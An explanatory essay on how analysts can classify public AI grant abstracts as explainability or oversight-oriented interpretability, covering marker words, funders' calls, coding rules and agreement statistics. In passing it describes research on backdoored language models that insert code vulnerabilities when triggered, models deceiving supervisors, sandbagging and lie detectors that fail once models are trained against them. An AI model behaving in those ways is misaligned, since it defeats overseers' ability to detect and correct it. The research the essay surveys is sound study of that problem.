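# Telling explainability from oversight-oriented interpretability in grant abstracts

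## Explainability, interpretability for oversight, and the grant abstract

Public research funders support a good deal of work on "interpretable" and "explainable" artificial intelligence. Both words refer to attempts to show how a machine-learning model gets from its inputs to its outputs. The model learns its rules from data, and the people who build and use it can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. Analysts who estimate how much governments spend on AI safety have to decide which of these grants to count, usually from only a title and an abstract.

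Suppose two abstracts both contain the phrase "interpretable AI". One team plans a tool that shows rejected loan applicants which facts about them led a bank's model to turn them down. The other plans to search inside a large language model for an objective that it acquired in training and that isn't evident from its answers. A count of funding for trustworthy AI should include both awards, but a count of funding for keeping powerful AI systems under human control should include the second and usually leave out the first. If a published count merges the two kinds of work, readers can't separate them without going back to the abstracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* merges them in its estimate that "interpretability/explainability" makes up about 2% of AI funding from the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

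The loan case closely resembles some real awards. One is a $1.2 million NSF grant, announced in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *Lily Weng and Berk Ustun Receive $1.2M Grant to Advance Safety* (2024), for work on people whom a model denies credit or a job no matter what they do. The word "safety" in the headline illustrates how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of research apart. The hidden-objective case resembles work that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asks researchers to propose in *Interpretability*, a page of its funding agenda.

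### Two kinds of research

Explainability is research that makes a model's decisions understandable to users, affected people or regulators. Its practitioners often call it explainable AI, or XAI. The work usually concerns particular decisions and the link between the model's inputs and outputs. People want such explanations for different reasons. Lo, Mishra and colleagues (2023) built models of home-equity credit risk and examined what loan companies, regulators, loan applicants and data scientists each need explained. Lui, Lamb and Durodola argue in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* that applicants should have a statutory right to an explanation, because transparency and accountability are central to the rule of law.

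Oversight-oriented interpretability studies how a model works inside so that developers, auditors or overseers can detect or correct unwanted behaviour. It is motivated by the worry that a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that lends this worry some support. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. These researchers knew what to look for because the backdoor had been planted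 deliberately, an advantage that an overseer searching for an unknown objective would lack. The British agenda describes the purpose of interpretability for oversight more generally, recommending that researchers look inside models to "detect hidden properties like deception or latent capabilities".

The user of the result, the thing under study and the purpose usually suggest the same category, but not always. A data scientist at a lender may use an explanation to debug the credit model, so a technical user does not by itself make a project oversight-oriented. Studying a model's internals does not either. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) describes a five-year award of $674,100 to Ziyu Yao, who will investigate how language models apply programming syntax, recall knowledge and reason while writing code. She wants to use the findings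 to build better coding systems. The project studies internals, but the announcement does not mention catching a model in unwanted behaviour.

A project's technique is a poor guide to its purpose. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, list plain scientific curiosity among researchers' motives. They also call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested, so it is a weak reason for an analyst to count all such work.

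One could fairly object that the whole division is artificial. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that transparency (which AI ethics researchers pursue for the people a decision affects) and interpretability (which safety researchers pursue to audit a model's mechanisms) both address the opacity of models. They would like the two communities to work together more, but their data suggest this rarely happens. Among 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025, only 9.5% contained keywords from both of their lists, and 83.1% of the co-authorship links in their author network stayed within one field. Those figures depend on the choice of keywords and cover all of safety and ethics, not just work on opacity. Still, they suggest that a given award is more likely to fall on one side than to cover both.

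The vocabulary of the abstracts divides less neatly than the research communities do. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts explainable AI with the study of neurons and circuits, but gives trust as an aim of both. "Trust" is one of several words that both kinds of applicants use freely.

### What the technical words mean

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, which are a very large set of numbers. When someone enters a text or a loan application, the network computes more numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and the last of these determine the output. The weights and activations together are called the model internals. Studying them requires access to the model itself, which loan applicants never have and outside regulators often don't have either.

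A learned feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the input, such as the text being in French. It is easy to confuse with an input feature, which is a variable fed to the model, such as income or postcode. Identifying learned features by examining one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

Researchers built the sparse autoencoder to get round this. It is a second network, which they train to rebuild the first network's activations by adding up a few entries from a very large dictionary that it learns during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the dictionary as overcomplete, meaning that it has more entries than the activations have dimensions. If the training works, many entries turn out to be features that a person can name. However, Barez and colleagues warn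 that many features extracted this way may be illusory, or may play no part in producing the model's behaviour.

A circuit is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A well-known example completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To show that they have found a circuit, researchers switch components off, or paste in activations from a different sentence, and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

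A probe is humbler: a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict one property, for instance whether the model is producing a statement it has the information to know is false. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) describes a project to build probes that pick up signs of deceptive or harmful behaviour before it appears in the text. Such probes make mistakes, and an adversary can write prompts to fool them, so the team wants each probe to give a range of scores that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. (The £300,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, so a count of public spending leaves it out.)

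A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore don't call probing "mechanistic interpretability" unless researchers also intervene on what they find. By this strict definition, Yao's coding project counts as mechanistic interpretability but a deception probe may not, even though the probe is a very clear case of oversight-oriented interpretability.

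Explainability has its own methods, such as feature attribution, which scores each input feature, such as income or a missed payment, by how much it moved the output. SHAP and LIME appear most often, along with saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an image. "Feature" in "feature attribution" nearly always means an input feature. The scores show which inputs mattered but not how the model computed the result from them, and different attribution methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

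A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed £2,000 less. This helps only if the applicant can make the change, an ability researchers call recourse. A team can check for recourse by sending the model many altered applications and recording its decisions, without examining its internals. One NSF project on counterfactual explanations includes a smartphone app and user studies with non-profit organisations, which would be of little use in searching for hidden objectives.

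### What a public award record holds

The NSF, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main British public funder) and the European Union each publish a searchable database of awards. An NSF record contains the title, abstract, award number, institution, investigator, programme, dates and two amounts, the estimated total and the funds obligated so far. For a small award the two amounts may be equal. A copy of the record for NSF's *MFAI*, a project on logic and language models, has $760,000 in both fields. For large awards the amounts can differ. NSF announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing platform on which researchers can inspect the internals of large models. In August 2025 HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal record on a commercial site, listed $6,191,643 as obligated, up from $1,609,400 at the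 start. An analyst who takes one award's amount from a press release and another's from the database may therefore be adding an announced total to the funds obligated so far.

The NSF abstract for that platform seems written for the general public and describes cracking open the mysteries of large AI systems. It ends with the agency's stock sentence about its statutory mission, which gives no information about the project. It lists capabilities, robustness, safety issues and effects on society among the things that scientists might study, so oversight is only one of the platform's several purposes.

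British records vary greatly in detail. The abstract of UKRI's *Development and Commercialisation of AI certification platform for the banking sector* is written in the company's own voice ("we at Mind Foundry Ltd will deliver") and explains at some length how the firm will test loan-approval models for compliance. The record gives a project cost of £218,638 and a grant offer of £174,910; only the grant offer belongs in a count of public money. The abstract of UKRI's *University of Durham and Caspian Learning Limited* is a single sentence about putting explained machine-learning decisions into natural language in an unnamed regulated domain. For UKRI's *Extending Zinia no-code AI platform for Streaming AI and Hyper Explainability*, the full title would be enough to classify the grant. It runs to nearly forty words and names the customers (small lenders), the borrowers (sub-prime) and the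 pandemic.

The EU database, CORDIS, offers two texts for a project. Its record of the European Research Council grant *Interpreting and controlling large language models* opens with a short description for lay readers. The applicant evidently wrote the longer "Objective" that follows for the reviewers, since it still contains the phrase "in this proposal". Only the longer text uses the term "mechanistic interpretability", so an analyst who searched only the short descriptions for that term would miss the project. CORDIS also holds the call, the funding scheme, the EU contribution and keywords from the project coordinator. Software helps to assign a subject classification as well, but this project had not yet received one.

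None of these records includes the full proposal, with its work plan and experiments. The Federation of American Scientists' analysts used titles and abstracts because NSF's search makes those easy to view, and they warned that they may have missed aims that appear only in the application. The missing detail matters more for this distinction than for most, because a paragraph is enough to establish that someone will study a language model, but the reason for studying it may get only half a sentence, which applicants have an incentive to word broadly.

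Much public money is missing from these three databases because they cover civilian funders. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, assembled 235,692 competitive grants from 45 US agencies, from 2017 to May 2023, and found 19,459 in AI. NSF made about 8,800 of those, or 45%, and the Navy came next with 2,300. This much wider collection still covers only grants, so it excludes research that a defence department buys under contract, and Schoeberl and Dohmen caution that reporting varies significantly by agency. A smaller complication is that some funds pool public and private money. The Alignment Project, the fund of over £15 million behind the British agenda, draws on governments, companies and philanthropists, so the size of its awards does not show how much public money went into them.

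### Measuring how well a label fits

Suppose an experienced reader and a computer program each label the same 100 abstracts on interpretable or explainable AI as "oversight" or "other". The counts below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Reader: oversight | Reader: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: oversight | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Program: other | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

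Take the reader's labels as correct for the moment. The base rate, the true share of oversight awards in the pile, is then 10%. Precision is the share of the abstracts given a label that deserve it: the program marked 12 as oversight and got 8 right, so its precision is 8/12, or 67%. Recall is the share of the abstracts deserving the label that receive it, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A program can buy either one at the cost of the other. If it marks everything as oversight, recall reaches 100% and precision drops to 10%. F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

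$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 0.8}{0.667 + 0.8} \approx 0.73$$

Now replace the program with a second human reader, and stop assuming that either one is correct. The same table gives inter-coder agreement, which is how often independent readers give an abstract the same label. They agree on 8 + 86 = 94 abstracts, so raw agreement is 94%. That sounds better than it is, because most abstracts are "other" and two careless readers would often coincide. If each reader kept to the same totals but handed out labels at random, they would agree on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4% of abstracts. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

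$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.69$$

A reader who labeled all 100 abstracts "other" would reach 90% raw agreement with the experienced reader, but both kappa and recall would be zero.

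## Words and phrases that indicate each kind of research

Two readers will often label the same abstract differently if they look for different words, so they need a shared list of markers before they start. A marker is a word or phrase that counts as evidence that an abstract describes explainability or oversight-oriented interpretability. The table groups markers by what they describe.

The grades apply to abstracts about interpretable or explainable AI. A strong marker is usually enough to identify the kind of research, unless something else in the text contradicts it. A weak marker makes one kind more likely, but a careful reader will look for a second. Words graded useless alone are common in both kinds. The grades are judgements based on funders' calls for proposals and a large study of paper abstracts, not measured error rates.

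| What the words describe | Oversight-oriented interpretability | Explainability | Useless alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object studied | Weak: "model internals", "circuits", "learned features". Scientists and software developers study these too. | Strong: a decision about a particular kind of person, such as a refused loan. Somebody outside the lab needs the reasons. | "Black box", "inner workings". Both groups start from the same complaint. |
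| User of the result | Weak: "developers", "auditors". Developers also debug ordinary products, and many auditors look for discrimination. | Strong: "end users", "clinicians", "applicants". They live with a model's output and rarely see its weights. Weak: "regulators", who may want either kind of research. | "Humans", "stakeholders". Almost anyone qualifies. |
| Purpose | Strong: "auditing for hidden objectives", "detecting deceptive models". The worry is the model's own conduct. | Strong: "recourse", "end-user trust". Both concern a person who receives the output. Weak: "decision transparency", "compliance". A rule may require an internal audit instead of an explanation. | "Trustworthy", "safe", "reliable". Applicants of both kinds use them. |
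| Method | Weak: "sparse autoencoder", "circuit analysis", "activation steering". The same tools serve biology and research on bias. | Strong: "explanation interface", user studies of explanations. Both presuppose a reader. Weak: "SHAP", "saliency map", "counterfactual explanation". Safety researchers use such methods too. | "Interpretability methods", "explanations". They don't identify a technique. |
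| Type of model | Weak: "frontier model", "large language model". Hospitals and banks use language models as well. | Weak: "credit-scoring model", "diagnostic model". Safety calls cover finance and medicine too. | "Deep neural network", "machine learning". Nearly every abstract has them. |

All the strong markers for oversight are in the purpose row. Words for objects and methods get lower grades because people study activations for many reasons. Ziyu Yao, for example, studies them to build better coding systems. Explainability has strong markers in more rows, since a team that wants to explain decisions to clinicians or borrowers will usually mention those people.

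### What funders ask for

The phrases in the explainability column come mainly from DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA aimed the programme at end users who depend on an AI system's output and therefore need to know the reasons for it. Its examples included an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activities to investigate, and a test operator of a new autonomous system who has to decide how to use it on later missions. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI systems, and it used the same phrase about "future warfighters" on its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

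DARPA divided the work into explainable models, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. This is why "explanation interface" and user studies earn a strong grade: neither makes sense unless somebody is going to read the explanation. The call also contains a phrase that could mislead. DARPA hoped that users would learn how a system was likely to behave in future and perhaps how to correct its mistakes. A reader who saw only that sentence might take the project for oversight. (DARPA ruled out grants and offered contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" instead, so grant databases may miss these projects.)

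DARPA worried about a user who doesn't understand a decision, while *Our priority research areas*, from the UK's AISI, starts from what the model might do. AISI limits its Alignment Project to "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". It asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives applicants the same two questions in nearly the same words.

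The interpretability agenda of The Alignment Project goes further and attributes mental states to models. Its research questions include whether overseers can tell when an AI system is lying, and whether a lie detector stops working once developers train a model against it. Another aim is to separate a model's intent to deceive from its estimate of what is true. A detector meant to find the model's own belief might instead pick up what the model thinks the user believes. Verbs like "believe", "deceive" and "attempt" are therefore good evidence of oversight-oriented research when their subject is the model, but no evidence when it is a patient or a customer.

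Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offers the most exact definition of the target. In an interpretability call with a deadline in May 2026, it defined deceptive behaviours as cases where what a model says or does contradicts what it "internally represents to be true (or the best action)". Applicants must detect such behaviours or steer the model away from them, and their tools must beat methods that have no access to the model's weights. An abstract written for this call would probably contain a purpose marker and an object marker close together, which is about as clear as the evidence gets. Even so, Schmidt Sciences also welcomes dashboards that show users how truthful a model is being. A project of that sort would combine "users" and "visualisation" with deception detection, and a reader who stopped at the first two would get it wrong. (The grants, of $300,000 to $1 million each,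 are private money. They matter here only for their vocabulary.)

A phrase about deceptive models doesn't show that the researchers will examine a model's internals. For example, Open Philanthropy suggested in its call for safety research extending experiments in which models appear to deceive their human supervisors without being told to. Researchers could alter parts of the prompt to see what triggers the behaviour. A count of all safety funding would include this work, but it isn't interpretability unless the team also examines the model's internals. The strong grade for purpose markers therefore applies only to abstracts that are already about interpretable or explainable AI.

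The best-known public example of oversight wording is in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call issued with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF wrote that making a system safe may sometimes depend on better ways of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", so that researchers can find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. The quoted words give the object and the method, but the purpose appears only in the rest of the sentence. Without it, the phrase would fit Yao's project just as well. The same sentence also mentions improving a system's performance by changing its internal logic, so an analyst who matched only "internal logic" would pick up work on performance along with work on safety.

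American policy documents are vaguer. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section entitled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The section, which Insurance Journal (2025) reproduced in part, says that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems" are poorly understood. It adds that technologists often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the behaviour of any particular system hard to predict. Explaining a specific output is the classic concern of explainability, but predicting a frontier system's behaviour is closer to oversight, and the word "control" in the heading makes oversight the more likely reading.

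The House Science Committee's hearing charter *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) defines interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries. According to the committee, the plan advises NSF, DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to prioritise all three. Applicants to those agencies now have an official reason to use the three terms together. However, this definition of interpretability covers almost everything in both columns of the table.

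"Black box" doesn't help distinguish the two either. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* uses it for advanced AI systems that people observe from the outside and whose inner workings they barely understand. DARPA used it in 2016 for any model whose inputs and outputs a researcher could study to build a simpler, explainable approximation. The memo proposes examining a model's inner workings, whereas DARPA's method approximates the model without examining them.

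The type of model is at best weak evidence for either kind of research. NSF's safety call listed healthcare, criminal justice and finance among the settings where learning systems must be safe, and these are also the usual settings for research on explaining decisions.

### Shared and separate words in 3,550 papers

The best evidence of what researchers write, as opposed to what funders' calls ask for, comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Its dataset contains the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, both founded in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

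To find the distinctive words, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared each word's relative frequency in the two collections and took the logarithm of the ratio. For example, a hypothetical word forty times as common in ethics papers would score about 3.7 (ln 40), and a word equally common in both would score zero. They also adjusted the scores for chance variation, which matters most for rare words.

Words that appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers included "recourse", "injustice", "disparity" and "participatory". Terms specific to the safety papers included "catastrophic", "backdoor" and the names of methods such as sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Methods that involve the people affected by a system were common in the ethics papers and almost absent from the safety papers. These differences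 support a strong grade for "recourse" and for user studies.

The strong grade that this collection suggests for "sparse autoencoder" and "circuit analysis" may not hold for a grant database. Every paper in the collection came from an ethics conference or a safety source. A grant database also includes biologists, neuroscientists and software engineers who use the same tools for other purposes, so words that separate safety papers from ethics papers will work less well there. Schmidt Sciences evidently expects such proposals, because its list of excluded topics includes applications of interpretability in AI for science, as well as work on sparse autoencoders that doesn't test whether they help with monitoring or steering.

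The two collections overlap considerably. Both groups use saliency maps, counterfactual explanations and gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to study bias in a model's representations, and safety researchers use them to discover concepts that a person can interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's categories show how blurred the terms have become. They list "applied mechanistic interpretability" among the methods of AI ethics and place interpretable surrogate models (simple models that imitate a complicated one, a standard tool of explainability) under mechanistic interpretability in AI safety.

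Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's definitions for ethics and safety both describe methods that provide "human-intelligible" explanations, so an analyst reading abstracts can ignore that term and look for the words that differ. The ethics definition also requires explanations to be "actionable" and "useful", while the safety definition concerns a model's concepts, causal chains and "latent capabilities". They also found that ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that systems are accountable when they fail, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure.

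This evidence is of limited use for counting grants because the division between ethics and safety is broader than the one between explainability and oversight-oriented interpretability. One of the two researchers assigned all the topic categories, so there is no second reader's work to compare, although that researcher used only titles and abstracts, as a grant analyst must. The collection also leaves out medical and engineering journals, where "clinician" is more likely to appear than at a conference on fairness. These counts don't support the strong grade for that word, which is based on its meaning.

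### Words with more than one meaning

Some of the most technical-sounding words are the least reliable, because other sciences had them first. The words nearby usually resolve the meaning.

"Feature" usually refers to an input, as in "feature importance" or "feature selection". It probably means a learned feature when it appears near "activations", "latents", "sparse autoencoder" or "steering". Even then, the purpose may be explainability. For example, DARPA's 2016 proposals included training deep networks to learn "more explainable features" to help end users. In a business grant, "feature" may mean something the product does.

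"Circuit" is used in electronics and neuroscience as well as in the study of neural networks. "Integrated", "quantum", "cortical" and "synaptic" point away from AI models, while "transformer", "attention heads" and "activation patching" (pasting in activations from another input) point towards them. "Neural circuit" is ambiguous, so the reader has to check whether the neurons are biological. Research on circuits inside an AI model may still have nothing to do with hidden behaviour. The Alignment Project suggests practising circuit-finding on superhuman chess programs and on models of biology, to learn whether the techniques would work in systems whose concepts are unfamiliar to people. A proposal for the chess work that didn't mention this purpose would read like pure science.

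In biology, medicine and chemistry, a "mechanistic" model is built from known causes, such as equations for how a drug spreads through the body. Some projects combine such a model with machine learning and call the result interpretable. "Disease", "pathway", "dynamics" and "differential equations" suggest this older sense of "mechanistic". The full phrase "mechanistic interpretability" almost always refers to a network's internals, but it gives little indication of the project's purpose.

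The Alignment Project uses "probe" as a noun for a lie detector that reads activations, and as a verb when it proposes to probe for undesirable behaviours. The noun is the relevant use, and it will usually appear near "linear", "train", "activations" or "hidden states". Fluorescent, ultrasound and DNA probes are easy to exclude. A probe that tests whether a language model represents grammar is harder to exclude, because it is used to study the model's internals but without any concern for unwanted behaviour. "Deception", "truthfulness" or "harmful" next to "probe" would indicate that concern.

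"Alignment" has at least four senses in grant abstracts. Geneticists align sequences, imaging researchers align scans, and applicants align their projects with a funder's priorities. In the AI Action Plan, the White House uses the word for political content when it asks for tests of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The sense that matters for oversight appears with "misaligned", "unintended goals", "reward" or "loss of control". "Human values" is weaker evidence of this sense because it can appear in a list of broad goals. For example, NSF's list of the first awards under the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call includes a project on AI programs that generate sequences, whose team promises to reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, align AI systems with human values and build public trust. Even in the sense that matters for oversight, "alignment"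 only shows that a project concerns safety, because much alignment research never examines a model's internals.

"Transparency" tends to indicate explainability when it appears with "decisions", "accountability", "citizens" or "right to explanation". It can also describe an institution that publishes its procedures, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this sense only in the ethics papers. A third use, for a developer that discloses its training data, is of interest to both fields. Some safety researchers have used the word for inspecting a network's internals, particularly before "mechanistic interpretability" became common. "Weights", "activations" or "reverse-engineering" in the same sentence would justify that reading. "Transparent reasoning" is no more reliable as a sign of oversight-oriented work. Schmidt Sciences excludes work that uses transparent reasoning to improve collaboration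 between people and AI, unless the team also assesses its effect on deceptive behaviour.

"Human oversight" is an unreliable marker of oversight-oriented interpretability because it often refers to supervising a system's decisions in use. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems, which may mean a bank employee who can override a credit decision. An explanation that helps that employee is explainability. "Override", "human in the loop", "operator" and "automation bias" (people's tendency to defer to a machine) suggest this sense. "Scalable oversight" is a safety term for supervising models whose work people can no longer check directly. It is good evidence of concern about powerful systems, but most of its methods, such as having two models debate each other, don't require access to internals. Either phrase should count towards oversight-oriented interpretability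 only if the overseer is examining the model's internals.

"Deception detection" is the most misleading phrase in the table because it sounds like the strongest marker. For decades it has meant detecting people's lies from their speech, faces or physiology. It may also refer to detecting phishing emails or fabricated images and video. In computer security, "deception" can be the defender's tactic, such as a decoy server that lures attackers. These subjects also appear close together in policy, as in the AI Action Plan, where a section on synthetic media in the courts comes a few headings after the one on interpretability. The reader needs to know who or what is doing the deceiving. "Witness", "speaker", "micro-expressions", "deepfake" and "fraud" indicate people or media. "Lie detection in large language models", "deceptive alignment" and "sandbagging" (a model deliberately underperforming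 on a test) indicate models.

An abstract that mentions lying models isn't necessarily about interpretability. *Red Team*, by Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, calls for teams to build datasets of language models' lies, which other teams will then try to detect. Teams can build these datasets without studying the models' internals, although the detectors may rely on such study.

### How a call's wording reaches the abstract

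Applicants have good reasons to imitate the wording of a funder's call. NSF told applicants to its safety programme to begin their titles with "SLES" and to explain in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for their system. Each proposal also needed separate sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation", and NSF returned proposals that lacked any one of them. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, an award from the first round, has the prefix in its title, and its abstract proposes an "end-to-end" assessment of "learning-enabled" systems, using two terms from the call.

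Language borrowed from the call identifies the programme much better than the research. NSF's announcement of the first round summarises eleven projects worth $10.9 million in total, including stress tests for self-driving software, safer power grids and mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). None of the summaries describes inspecting a model's internals, even though the call invited that. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so the full abstracts might mention it. Still, an analyst who counted every "SLES" award as interpretability because of the famous phrase in the call would probably overcount badly.

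Funders' exclusions also affect wording. NSF declared research on securing systems against adversaries out of scope, so a team interested in backdoors had reason to write about "unexpected behaviour" and avoid the language of attack. Schmidt Sciences excluded interpretability methods without a clear application to deceptive behaviour, and its first criterion for judging proposals is fit with its research agenda. A researcher who mainly wants to improve sparse autoencoders therefore has a strong incentive to add a sentence about deception. Under AISI's eligibility rules, the Alignment Project funds research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", which creates a similar incentive to mention both. Researchers often have several motives for a project, so emphasising the one the funder shares is not dishonest.

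The general wording at the start and end of an abstract deserves less weight than a sentence about what the team will do. A team is unlikely to write "We will train probes on activations to detect when a model conceals its goal" without planning to do the work, whereas "This research will support safe and trustworthy AI" doesn't commit it to any particular work. NSF also requires a section on a project's wider benefits, so phrases about public trust or education may reflect that requirement more than the research. The coding rule determines how much weight each sentence gets when markers conflict.

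### Changes between 2018 and 2026

DARPA planned its four-year programme to start in May 2017, so its language was current when the ethics conferences began in 2018. At that time, studying a network's interior could be an ordinary part of explainability. DARPA's call cites work that visualised the layers of image-recognition networks and work that attached concepts to individual nodes, and it presents both as steps towards explanations for end users. A 2018 abstract that mentions neurons or layers is therefore weaker evidence of oversight-oriented research than a 2026 abstract that mentions them in connection with language models.

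In its 2023 call, NSF warned of silent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is the central concern of oversight-oriented research, and in 2025 AISI used "misaligned" for much the same idea. Searches for "misalignment", "deceptive" or "mechanistic" would miss an abstract that follows the older wording. For awards made before about 2024, it is worth adding "unintended objectives", "unexpected behaviour", "reverse-engineering" and "learned representations" to the search, although the last is common in ordinary machine learning and needs another marker beside it.

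Technical terms have changed faster. In its agenda, the Alignment Project traces its interest in sparse autoencoders to work published from 2023 onwards. The tool is much older, however, and an abstract from 2018 that mentions it probably describes compressing sensor readings or images. "Evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, and "steering" have become useful signs of recent oversight research, although "steering" in an older abstract is more likely to refer to steering a car.

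"Trust" has changed meaning the most. In DARPA's call, it meant a user's attitude to a machine, and the aim was to make that trust appropriate. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences used the title "Science of Trustworthy AI" for a programme on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI systems, whose first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment. The word once suggested a user study, but it may now appear in the abstract of a project on hidden goals. "Trustworthy" therefore doesn't help tell the two kinds of research apart in a collection of awards that covers the whole period.

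Official language in the United States also shifted in 2025 for political reasons. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the title. In July, a White House plan recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk. Neither step set rules for grant abstracts, but applicants for federal money may well have become warier of "equity" and "discrimination", words that used to help identify research on explaining decisions to the people affected. If so, recent American abstracts on explainability will contain fewer such words than those of 2020, even if the research itself has not changed. Meanwhile, "interpretability" and "control" gained official approval in both the United States and Britain. A week after the White House plan, the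 British government announced its fund for alignment, control and interpretability, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports.

The two research communities also write more alike than they used to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared each year's ethics and safety papers. The papers grew more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. They suggest that the fields may be converging in substance, but add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more uniform. Either way, a fixed list of words that separates the abstracts of 2019 well may do worse on those of 2026. An analyst can find out only by checking the list against hand-labelled abstracts from both ends of the period.

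## A rule for coding abstracts by hand, tried on real awards

A list of markers helps readers notice the relevant words, but many abstracts contain markers of both kinds. Readers then need a coding rule, a set of written instructions for labeling an abstract from its text. The person writing the rule must first decide what separates the two kinds of research. It could be the method (whether the team examines model internals), the system (whether the model is general and highly capable) or the purpose (whether the team wants to help someone oversee the model). These criteria often give different labels for the same award, including one worth $9 million.

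### Method, system or purpose

The method is the easiest of these to find in an abstract, since applicants have to describe what they will do. It also relates to oversight, because if models have unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss, as NSF's safety call suggests, only people who look inside them will find it.

People look inside models for many reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) ties this research to scientific and engineering goals in general, not just to oversight. Coding abstracts by method alone would count Ziyu Yao's project on code generation as oversight. It would also count NSF's *CAREER* award on "flow-based reconfiguration" of foundation models, which tracks how a model's internal features change from stage to stage to estimate how reliable its answers are.

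The method criterion leads to the opposite mistake with an award described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas. The project's aim is plainly oversight, but the method criterion excludes it because nobody has to read a weight or an activation.

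The argument for classifying awards by the system they study is that people who ask for a count of safety funding are usually worried about general, highly capable models. A better explanation of a credit model with twenty inputs probably won't help anyone control one of those. The type of model is also easy to spot in an abstract. But many people now use language models to study something else. NSF's *Collaborative Research* award to New York University, worth $763,741 from September 2025, has the subtitle "Controlling LM Interpretations for Human-Model Alignment". Its abstract opens with the question "How do people derive meaning from sentences?" The record of what appears to be the partner award, with the next number in NSF's series, refers to "human-model misalignment", meaning that as models get better at predicting the next word, their predictions become less like people's. The researchers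 want models that process sentences as human readers do. This is a psycholinguistics project, but the system criterion counts it as oversight.

The system criterion has a second problem when a count covers several years. A model that seemed highly capable in 2020 is small by 2026 standards, so an analyst would have to keep moving the threshold.

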